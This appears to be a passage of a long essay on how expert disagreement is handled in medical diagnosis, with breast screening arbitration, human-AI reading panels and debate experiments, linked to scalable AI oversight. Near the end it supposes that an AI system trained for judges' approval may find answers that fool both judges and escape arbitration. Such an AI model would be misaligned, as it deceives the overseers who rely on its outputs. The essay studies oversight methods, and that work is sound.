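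Thomas Kelly (2005) objects to splitting the difference because people should believe what the evidence supports. Suppose a slide supports a 20% probability of cancer, and one pathologist says 20% while the other says 80%. If both move to 50%, the one who read the slide correctly becomes less accurate. Kelly later accepted that a colleague's opinion is some evidence, but argued that it should be weighed together with the slide. But the pathologist who misread the slide may feel just as sure as the other, so neither can easily tell which of them should hold firm.

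Moving towards a colleague's opinion makes sense when the disagreement might come from a slip, and pathologists often changed their own answers in the repeat readings. The case for moving is less clear when the two belong to different schools of thought. Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither side regards the other as equally good at judging such matters. A pathologist who thinks another school exaggerates the danger of most moles could likewise deny that its members are equally good judges, and the equal weight view would then give that pathologist little reason to move.

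### Votes on skin lesions and mammograms

A majority vote gives every judge equal weight, whether or not they want to change their answer. In 2016 Ralf Kurvers and colleagues tested when combining doctors' answers produces better diagnoses than the best doctor in the group. They used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, and combined them by majority vote or by taking the most confident doctor's answer. The combined diagnosis was better than the best doctor's only when the doctors were similarly accurate, and it was worse when their accuracy differed too much. This held for groups of different sizes and for best doctors of different ability.

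Condorcet's reasoning about independent votes explains the pattern. Suppose the best of three doctors is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right with probability q. The majority is right if both of the others are, or if the best doctor and exactly one of the others are:

P(majority is right) = q² + 0.9 × 2q(1 − q)

This is 93% when q is 80% and 87% when q is 70%. The break-even point is 75%. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same condition for images of the lower spine. It adds that if nobody knows who the best reader is, combining the readings is better than relying on a reader picked at random. A developer who knows who the best reader is may do better to rely on that person.

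Pooling clinicians' decisions can reduce both misses and false alarms. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, pooled radiologists' separate decisions about whether to recall women after a mammogram. Compared with single radiologists, the pooled decisions recalled more of the women who had cancer and fewer of those who didn't. Simply recalling women more readily would have increased false alarms, so voting must have removed real errors.

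Besides the majority rule, Wolf and colleagues tested a quorum rule, which recalls a woman if at least a set number of radiologists would recall her. Someone has to choose that number. Suppose three independent radiologists each catch 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women, and they read mammograms from 100 women with cancer and 100 healthy women.

| Radiologists needed for a recall | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total cost, first doctor's weights | Total cost, second doctor's weights |
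|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.8 | 27.1 | 34 | 87 |
| Two of three | 10.4 | 2.8 | 96 | 81 |
| All three | 48.8 | 0.1 | 439 | 342 |

The weights are those of the two doctors who disagreed about the borderline biopsy. The doctor who counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm would recall a woman on a single vote, while the other would want a majority. Voting makes the readings more accurate, but the two doctors still disagree about how many votes should be enough for a recall.

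*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) combined physicians' lists of possible diagnoses for written cases from general medicine. Groups of two were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of non-specialists were also more accurate than individual specialists working on cases in the specialists' own field. A panel can therefore make up for some lack of expertise, at least on cases with an agreed answer.

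### Second opinions on breast biopsies

*Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) simulated second opinions using existing readings from the breast biopsy study. It used every ordered group of three pathologists who had read the same slide, which gave 5,145,480 combinations. If the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third pathologist's reading decided, unless all three differed, in which case the slide got the middle diagnosis. The twelve strategies differed in when the first pathologist would seek another opinion and in how many breast biopsies the readers usually saw.

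| Strategy | Diagnoses that differed from the expert panel's |
|---|---|
| One pathologist | 24.7% |
| Second opinion only if the first diagnosis is invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Second opinion if the first pathologist wants one or laboratory policy requires it | 19.2% |
| Second opinion on every slide | 18.1% |
| One pathologist who reads at least ten breast biopsies a week | 21.5% |
| Second opinion on every slide, using only such high-volume pathologists | 14.3% |

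About two thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of these policies require one for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer. Requiring a second opinion for these diagnoses was the only strategy tested that had no statistically significant benefit. Pathologists already agree on nearly all invasive cancers, so a second reader has little to correct.

The pathologists' own doubts were a better guide. They wanted a second opinion on 35% of the readings, and in 71% of those cases their laboratory's policy wouldn't have required one. Getting a second opinion whenever the pathologist wanted one or a policy required it would have reduced the error rate by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for a second opinion on every slide. An overseer could therefore save much work by letting judges ask for help. But second opinions also reduced errors somewhat on slides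 that the first pathologist considered straightforward, so judges don't recognize every case where a second opinion would help.

Atypia remained the problem, since single readers differed from the panel on 52.2% of these slides and the figure stayed above 34% under every strategy. Voting helped even though the average pathologist was wrong more often than right, because the errors went both ways. In the original study, 35% of readings of atypia were too mild by the panel's standard and 17% were too serious. If every slide had divided readers in those proportions, at least two of three independent readers would err on the mild side 28% of the time and on the serious side 8% of the time, so the final diagnosis would be wrong in about 36% of cases. Real slides differ in difficulty, and where most pathologists make the same mistake, a third reader is likely to make it too.

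Voting also corrected some mistakes better than others. With a second opinion on every slide, diagnoses more serious than the panel's fell by 39%, from 9.9% to 6.0%, while milder ones fell by only 18%, from 14.8% to 12.1%. This suggests that readers agreed with each other more often on the milder diagnoses, either because the slides misled them in the same way or because they set a higher bar than the panel for calling tissue abnormal. If the higher bar is the cause, another reader from the same population will mostly confirm the milder diagnosis.

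Elmore and colleagues also compared the results of separate groups reading the same slide. Two single pathologists agreed 70.4% of the time, while two final diagnoses that included second opinions agreed 79.3% of the time. Kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.71. Second opinions would therefore make a woman's diagnosis depend less on which pathologists read her biopsy, though a different group would still give her a different category about one time in five. The test set had far more difficult slides than an ordinary caseload, which raises all of these error rates.

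### Three experts at one microscope

The panels that set the reference diagnoses discussed their disagreements instead of voting. Oster and colleagues report that when the three experts' separate readings of a breast slide differed, the experts received their own earlier diagnoses and looked at the slide again together through a microscope with several eyepieces. A facilitator led them in discussing the disputed features and criteria until all three agreed.

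The discussions usually ended with the diagnosis a vote would have given. According to The ASCO Post, 650 of the experts' 720 first readings matched the final diagnosis. The experts had agreed from the start on 180 slides, which account for 540 of the matches. The other 110 matches came from the 180 readings of the 60 disputed slides. There would have been 120 if the original majority had prevailed on every disputed slide. The shortfall of ten means that the original majority's diagnosis became the final one on 50 to 55 of the 60 slides. On the other five to ten, the experts either overturned a majority or had started with three different answers. The final diagnoses don't show whether an outnumbered expert was persuaded or simply gave way.

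The three panel members in the skin biopsy study followed a similar procedure. *Achieving consensus for the histopathologic diagnosis of melanocytic lesions* traces most of their early disagreements to different thresholds, so at least one expert must often have accepted a colleague's threshold for the panel to agree on a reference diagnosis. This is a reasonable way to produce a usable answer, but it doesn't show that the agreed threshold predicts which growths would become dangerous.

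The eight experts in the German melanoma study voted and didn't have to reach a consensus. They disagreed on 368 growths, and a majority of five to seven decided the label for 296 of them, according to *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*. The votes at least show which labels were contested. When a panel talks until it agrees, that information is lost unless someone keeps the first readings.

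### Disputes over sleep recordings

The most detailed evidence about which disagreements remain after discussion comes from sleep medicine, which is outside the three specialties. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) divided 36 sleep technologists into twelve panels of three. Each panel received one patient's overnight recording of brain waves and other signals and had to label every 30-second window as wakefulness or one of four sleep stages.

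In small early trials, three experts met in person. Jokes about each other's grading sometimes distracted them, and the most dominant or apparently most expert member could sway the result. In the main study, the experts therefore worked online under pseudonyms. After classifying the whole recording alone, they took one turn each reviewing the disputed windows. The reviewer saw the others' latest answers and reasons, chose a stage, cited at least one of 36 rules based on the profession's guidelines, and stated how far the evidence for that rule was present.

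The panels initially disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows. By the end they had resolved 2,876 of these disagreements and left 1,667 (37%) open. Full agreement rose from 56% of all windows to 84%.

Schaekermann and colleagues then estimated how features of a dispute changed the odds that it would go unresolved. Values above 1 in the table mean that disputes with that feature were harder to resolve.

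| Feature of the dispute | Odds of staying unresolved, compared with disputes without it |
|---|---|
| Only some members cited slow brain waves | 167 |
| Only some cited weak, mixed-frequency brain waves | 8.7 |
| Patient had Parkinson's disease rather than good health | 2.5 |
| Members used different frequency filters | 2.3 |
| Members had different levels of experience | 1.8 |
| Members had different credentials | 0.39 |
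| Only some cited a major body movement | 0.06 |

Disputes about body movements were easy to settle, perhaps because a movement is obvious once someone points to it. Disputes about slow waves are harder to settle. Under the usual rules, a window counts as the deepest stage of sleep if slow waves fill at least 20% of it, or six seconds. Two experts can agree that slow waves are present but differ about whether they last five seconds or seven, and that small difference changes the stage. Small differences in measurement had a similar effect at the PD-L1 cut-offs in lung cancer.

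The figure of 167 overstates how much this explains. An expert who chooses the deepest stage will cite slow waves, and one who chooses another stage usually won't, so citing different features is partly a result of disagreeing about the stage. The figures for experience, credentials and illness rest on small samples, because they compare whole panels or patients. There were only twelve of each, and only three of the patients had Parkinson's disease.

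Some disagreements came from how the signals were displayed. Experts who scaled the signals differently were more likely to disagree at first, but this made no significant difference to whether they could resolve the disagreement. In the early trials, adjusting the display settings sometimes produced agreement without any argument, because the experts had been viewing the same signal with different settings.

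One participant said, "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective." Another thought that truly subjective cases should stay marked as such. But the study can't show that the remaining 37% were all principled disagreements. Each expert had only one turn, so another round might have resolved some of them. Conversely, some experts may have gone along with their colleagues on windows where their own view was defensible.

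### More accurate, or only more uniform?

The sleep experts thought their final classifications were more trustworthy than their first ones, but there was no independent answer to check them against. After discussion, the share of the night that panels classified as REM sleep fell significantly on average, with changes from −7.5 to +1.4 percentage points. This could matter to patients, because doctors use that share in diagnosing several conditions. Correcting only slips that were equally likely in either direction should not have produced a consistent shift, so discussion either corrected a common tendency to see too much REM sleep or spread a stricter reading that may be no more accurate.

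The same problem affects a widely used comparison from eye care. Schaekermann and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which discussion among experts caught more disease than their majority vote did. But the reference standard was the experts' own diagnosis after discussion, so the vote could never do better than the discussion. Some of the findings that the vote missed may well have been real, since one attentive expert can notice a tiny lesion that two colleagues overlooked, and discussion gives them a chance to look again before outvoting that expert. To show that discussion makes diagnoses more accurate, researchers would need another test or later follow-up.

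There is better evidence outside medicine. Schaekermann and colleagues cite experiments in which crowd workers labelled texts that had reference answers. Exchanging written arguments made the workers more accurate than combining their separate answers by computer, and live discussion helped further. Arguments can also help people who weren't in the discussion. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Huang, 2020) found that ten non-specialist eye care professionals better understood cases they had got wrong when they saw the experts' discussions as well as the cases. But crowd workers on a task with clear answers are in a very different position from two schools of pathologists, and people who learn the experts' reasons also learn their thresholds.

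Separate votes on mammograms therefore have stronger support than discussion does, because researchers can check the decisions against later cancer diagnoses. For borderline tissue, studies of both methods have mainly shown that diagnoses move closer together or closer to an expert panel's. A fair test of discussion would have some experts reread the cases alone, some see their colleagues' votes, and some see both the votes and the reasons. The sleep study had no group that reread alone, so rereading might explain part of the agreement attributed to discussion.

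A developer should therefore be careful about treating agreement as evidence that labels are correct. If three pathologists discuss each slide until they agree, and a reward model learns from their final labels, the training data will show no disagreement, even on slides where another panel might have chosen differently.

### Physicians and AI models in one group

AI models on a panel share many errors, so adding a human might help even when each model is more accurate than the human. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases from general medicine, again outside the three specialties. Physicians had supplied 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses through an online platform. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each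 for its five most likely diagnoses.

To combine the lists, the researchers first matched different names for the same disease. A diagnosis got one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one, because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

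Together, the five models did better than 85% of the physicians. Yet adding one physician to any single model improved the result, and adding more physicians improved it further. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was worse than the average physician, generally helped a little.

This worked because the physicians and the models made different mistakes. Each model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, a single physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five had listed it 55% to 65% of the time. So in at least a tenth of all cases, a single physician listed the correct diagnosis when a given model did not. The models' answers were more similar to each other than to the physicians' answers, especially when the models were wrong.

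The large number of possible answers also helped. The medical vocabulary that Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 83,000 disorders, so clinicians who are wrong are less likely to agree with each other than clinicians who are right. On a yes-or-no question about cancer, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. The benefit could therefore be smaller for pathologists choosing among four categories. The researchers excluded cases with images, so the study doesn't test this. They also warn that editors may have selected cases for their educational value, which probably makes the gains larger than they would be in a clinic.

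These models are now old, and adding physicians helped the best model least. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, gives a less favourable picture of human help. Clinicians using ordinary resources scored 75% on diagnostic problems. Those who worked with an AI system scored 85% when the system gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first. The system alone scored 90%, but its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant.

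The two studies combined opinions differently. In the trial, the clinicians saw a summary of where they and the AI system agreed and disagreed, then made the decision themselves. Zöller and colleagues combined the opinions with a formula, and the physicians never saw the models' answers, so the models couldn't influence them. A developer who wants human judges to catch an AI system's mistakes may do better to collect their verdicts before showing them the system's.

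The formula needs an answer key to set its weights. Zöller and colleagues had one because editors had checked that each case contained enough information to support its diagnosis. The two doctors who agree on a 20% risk have no answer key for whether to operate. If an AI model cast the deciding vote, its choice would depend on how it was trained to weigh a missed cancer against needless surgery.

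## How breast screening handles readers who disagree

European breast screening programmes routinely deal with expert disagreement. Two readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms. If only one of them would recall her for more tests, the decision goes to a third reader or a meeting. In the United States, one reader per mammogram is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Later diagnoses reveal many of the readers' mistakes, so the European data show roughly how often each way of settling a dispute leads to mistakes.

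### From two readings to one decision

Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues followed 487,118 of them for two years in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022). Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), with 2 meaning "probably benign". If both give only 1s, the woman gets a negative result. If one or both give a 2 or higher, they discuss the mammograms and decide whether to recall her, consulting a third radiologist if they still disagree. They dismiss some cases that both had scored 2 or higher.

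English centres vary more. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data from a trial in which 13 centres sent disputes to a third reader and 33 sent them to a group. The second reader could see the first reader's decision for about two thirds of the 1.1 million women. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if that decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader cleared a woman, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

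Some second readers therefore seem to go along with a recall they would otherwise have questioned, and many centres don't send a recall to arbitration if both readers agree on it. Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second recalled slightly fewer women in the end (3.96% against 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. Hiding the decision may not fully explain the lower recall rate, because the first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, and they had no earlier decision to see.

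### Cancers among the disputed cases

For 35,818 women, or 7.4%, one of the two Norwegian radiologists scored the mammograms as normal and the other did not. The radiologists recalled a quarter of these women and found 697 cancers, 23% of all the cancers detected in the screening round.

The radiologists discussed and dismissed the other 27,008 disputed cases. Within two years, 340 of those women (1.3%) had a breast cancer diagnosis. Of these cancers, 97 were interval cancers, meaning they were diagnosed between screenings after a clear result, and 243 were found at the next screening. Women in this dismissed group had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women who had two normal readings, so the original suspicion was some evidence of risk even when the radiologists rejected it. But not all 340 dismissals were necessarily mistakes, since some of the cancers may have grown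 later or appeared somewhere other than the spot that worried the first radiologist.

Smaller British audits give similar figures. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, reports that arbiters in Coventry recalled 27% of 5,635 disputed cases, and 8.4% of the recalled women had cancer. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, found a recall rate of 38% and 40 cancers among 815 disputed cases. Williams, Deane and colleagues (2021), in *Does arbitration work?*, traced 829 women in Shrewsbury whose cases the arbiters had dismissed, and 11 of them had a cancer on the same side at the next screening.

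*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) covers 401,682 English women whose two readers had not seen each other's decisions. The readers disagreed on 6.4% of first screenings and 2.8% of later ones, when they had earlier mammograms for comparison. Kappa was 0.62 for both, so it did not reflect this difference.

By the end of the next screening round, 6,856 of these women had a cancer diagnosis. Both readers had wanted to recall 47% of them, only one had wanted to recall another 10%, and neither had wanted to recall the remaining 43%. Many cancers in the last group were probably too small to see or had not yet formed. Still, reviewing only the disputed cases can't catch any of the cancers in that group.

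### Three rules for the same readings

The counts in these two studies allow a rough comparison of arbitration with two simpler rules: recalling a woman if either reader flags her, and recalling her only if both do.

| Rule | Norway: women recalled | Norway: cancers found | England: women recalled | England: cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either reader | 50,022 (10.3%) | up to 3,418 | 26,929 (6.7%) | up to 3,931 |
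| Arbitration (actual result) | 19,780 (4.1%) | 3,024 | 15,979 (4.0%) | 3,539 |
| Both readers | 14,204 (2.9%) | up to 2,381 | 12,667 (3.2%) | up to 3,251 |

The "up to" figures assume that a recall would have found every cancer that doctors diagnosed by the next screening. This assumption is generous, because 59 Norwegian women had an interval cancer after a recall that found nothing.

In Norway, moving from "both" to arbitration adds 4,933 false alarms and finds 643 more cancers, or about 8 false alarms for each extra cancer. Moving from arbitration to "either" adds 29,848 false alarms and finds at most 394 more cancers, or about 76 for each. Arbitration is therefore the best of the three rules for anyone who thinks missing a cancer is between 8 and 76 times as bad as a false alarm. The English range is narrower, from 10.5 to 27. One likely reason is that Norwegian radiologists send even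 "probably benign" findings to the meeting, so the "either" rule would recall many more women there.

The two doctors who disagreed about the borderline biopsy would choose different rules in Norway. The one who counts a miss as 9 times as bad as a false alarm would choose arbitration, and the one who counts it as just over twice as bad would recall only women whom both readers flagged. But in their weights, a false alarm meant an unnecessary operation. Most recalled women only have more imaging, so both doctors might accept more false alarms here. More accurate readers would improve the results under all three rules, but someone would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to find one more cancer.

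*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 English women. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them, while two readers with arbitration recalled 4.08%. The programme found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had flagged. Compared with a single reader, arbitration probably reduced recalls and found more cancers, so it isn't purely a trade between harms. However, the cancer count leaves out any that the arbiters wrongly dismissed.

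It is also unclear how much the extra cancers matter. In Norway, 25% of the cancers that only one radiologist flagged were DCIS, which may never become dangerous, compared with 16% of those that both flagged. But 113 of the 117 interval cancers that followed a dismissal were invasive.

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) report that, compared with single reading, double reading with consensus or arbitration finds 37 more cancers per 100,000 mammograms and causes 443 more false alarms. Ten members of the expert panel called the benefit small, nine called it moderate and one abstained. They all had the same figures, so this looks much more like principled disagreement than like a slip.

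### AI as one of the readers

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with AI support. The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images, as Lund University explains.

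*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that the reading workload fell by 44% with AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives recall rates for the first 80,033 women of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and a false-alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups.

A higher detection rate could mean more overdiagnosis, so interval cancers are a better test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared them in the two groups. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. This showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully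 worse, but the 12% drop was not statistically significant. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. Specificity, the share of healthy women that screening clears, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

MASAI achieved this with far fewer second opinions. A 44% cut in readings implies that nearly nine women in ten had only one human reader, so most had no second radiologist who could disagree with the first. The AI system's score determined which women got a second reader. In Norwegian data, the version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, so most cancers would still get two readers under this rule.

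The German study PRAIM kept both radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used AI support with 201,079 for whom neither did. The system labelled 57% of all examinations as normal. If a radiologist using it cleared an examination that it rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. If any suspicion remained, the two readers met with a head radiologist.

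Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, with recall rates of 3.7% and 3.8%. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, because the radiologists chose when to use the system. Some used it to read the examinations labelled normal and then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom worked for the system's maker, adjusted the results for this. DCIS accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers found per 1,000 women, so part of the gain may be overdiagnosis.

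### When the AI system and the radiologists differ

PRAIM radiologists saw 2,233 alerts about examinations they had just cleared. They changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 541 recalls that found 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations to the meeting despite a "normal" label, which led to 1,905 recalls that found 20 cancers. Recalls after an accepted alert found cancer 38% of the time, compared with 1% for recalls that went against a "normal" label.

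The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial gives a more direct comparison. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues describe it in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*. Two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If at least one of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus meeting.

| Who flagged the case | Cases | Share the meeting recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
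|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 14.2% | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 | 22% |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 57.2% | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 137 | 34.2% |

The meeting recalled only the 86 AI-only cases it found most convincing, so the 22% in the second row doesn't show that it should have recalled them all. The other 1,800 may contain few cancers. The meeting's decisions in the third and fourth rows are harder to justify. The two groups are almost the same size, and the meeting recalled more women when two radiologists agreed, yet it found nearly seven times as many cancers when the AI system and one radiologist agreed. It seems to have given too much weight to agreement between humans. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers suggest that radiologists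 may mistrust the AI system, but also that it may respond to signs they find less obvious.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what arbiters do with such signs. They took old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, replaced the second reader with a Google system, and had 22 readers arbitrate the cases again. Several of the researchers worked for Google. Because the team knew which women later had cancer, they could check whether the system had flagged cancers that the original readers missed.

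| Share flagged or recalled | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

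Before arbitration, the human and the AI system together flagged about a third of the cancers that would otherwise have been found later. The arbiters dismissed most of these, which removed most of the AI system's advantage and left the AI pairing only slightly ahead of two human readers. They dismissed about 3,900 false alarms and about 117 cancers, or 33 false alarms for each cancer, which may be a reasonable trade.

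The arbiters overruled the system on 93 women who had or later developed cancer. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of these women. The system had marked the wrong place in 36 of them and only the cancer in 24 others. Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all the cases arbitrated with AI, so they may have reassured the arbiters. Using AI as the second reader raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, though Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40%.

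Some of this suspicion of AI helps readers catch errors. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which second readers of mammograms from 220 women were given a first opinion from either a radiologist or an AI system. The odds that they overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI system. They corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew whether a radiologist or the AI system had made them, and 13.6% when they didn't. But they also dismissed 13 correct findings by the AI system.

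### What carries over to AI oversight

A developer could copy much of this procedure. Judges would give their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, and only disputed or suspicious cases would get a longer review. In Norway, about one woman in ten has her case reviewed this way. The developer would also keep the original verdicts and check later what happened to the cases that the reviewers dismissed.

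The London results show that arbitrators who can't see what an AI system has found will often overrule it when it is right. This limit of arbitration matters more as AI systems improve. Training the next version on the arbitrators' verdicts would make the problem worse, because it would learn not to flag the 24 cancers that the current system marked correctly. Debate and AI-assisted evaluation are meant to help judges in this position.

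Screening developers can avoid that mistake by training on later diagnoses instead. Many tasks that need scalable oversight have no equivalent to a later diagnosis, or it arrives too late to help. In screening, a recall also provides new information, such as a biopsy result, while sending an AI system's research plan to another reviewer may produce only another opinion.

Mammograms also don't adapt to the people who read them, so a programme that measures its readers' error rates this year can expect similar rates next year. But an AI system trained to win its judges' approval may drift towards the kinds of answers they get wrong. The English cancers that neither reader flagged escaped arbitration even though nobody was trying to hide them. If the AI system finds answers that fool both judges, those answers will escape arbitration too.

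## Experiments on debate with judges who start out divided

Debate might help judges such as the arbiters in breast screening, because they would hear the case for each answer before deciding. Several recent experiments test this with judges who lean towards the wrong answer or disagree with each other before the debate.

### Judges who start from a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 non-experts recruited through Prolific. The questions came from ten areas of science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic flight. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that engineers have or have not managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. About half chose the false one. All participants then chose between two more specific statements,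 read a debate about them and, in the main experiment, chose again.

The general belief matters because it makes one of the specific answers more plausible. For example, the US government banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never worked will easily believe that the government gave up on them because they weren't viable.

Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each wrote three short arguments, without seeing the other's argument for that round. In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, a single copy argued for either the true or the false answer, and the judge could question it.

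| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58% | 68% |
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55% | 66% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61% | 70% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57% | 73% |

Debate raised the number of correct judges from 38 to 53. Nineteen judges switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. If those 23 judges had changed their answers at random, we would expect about 13 or 14 corrections and 9 or 10 new mistakes, so the debates probably conveyed something true. In consultancy, 16 judges switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet confidence rose more than after a debate.

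The comparison between debate and consultancy is less certain than the gain within the debate group. The debate judges started lower and so had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was nine percentage points higher than the consultancy judges', but chance could easily produce a gap of that size in groups this small.

Debate also left much of the original division in place. The gap in accuracy between judges with true and false general beliefs shrank from 42 points to 26, and those with a false belief still did slightly worse than a coin toss. Accuracy can also rise without any rise in agreement. If the judges' answers were independent, two judges chosen at random would have matched about 52% of the time before the debate and 51% after it, even though accuracy rose by 16 points, because the group went from mostly wrong to mostly right. Judges who faced the same question probably matched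 more often than that. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that human judges' performance varied less in debate than in consultancy, but this also doesn't show how often they gave the same answer to the same question.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction spreads to related questions. Another 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different one from the same area. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, so there is little evidence yet that debate changes the general belief behind a wrong answer.

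### Voting and discussion after a debate

To see whether several judges would do better than one, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, which never met, and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

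Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy of any method the researchers tried with people, but it beat plain voting by only two groups out of 72. Under each method, 14 more groups reached the correct answer after the debate than before it. The final figures are also close to the 65% that Condorcet's formula predicts for a majority of three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time.

Voting made the choice of judges more important. After the debate, groups in which most members had started with a true general belief were right 83% of the time, and groups in which most had started with a false one were right 42% of the time. The gap was 42 points, compared with 26 for individual judges. A developer who used such juries would therefore need to know which beliefs are common among its recruits, and on a question without an answer key it couldn't tell which beliefs to correct for.

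In this study, 74% of judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right, compared with 61% of all judges, so confidence was a useful signal of accuracy. This pattern would be expected when a debate supplies a decisive fact that some judges notice and others miss. It may not hold when most people make the same mistake, as Koriat's experiments showed.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people talked in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Six of them switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. Another 105 people each joined a discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant.

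### Panels of language models

Carro and colleagues repeated their experiments with AI models as judges, all of which scored lower than the debaters on standard tests. In some runs, they instructed the judge to hold a general belief, which was true half the time and false otherwise, and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned a belief, all runs | Assigned a false belief |
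|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% | 17% → 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% | 4% → 20% |

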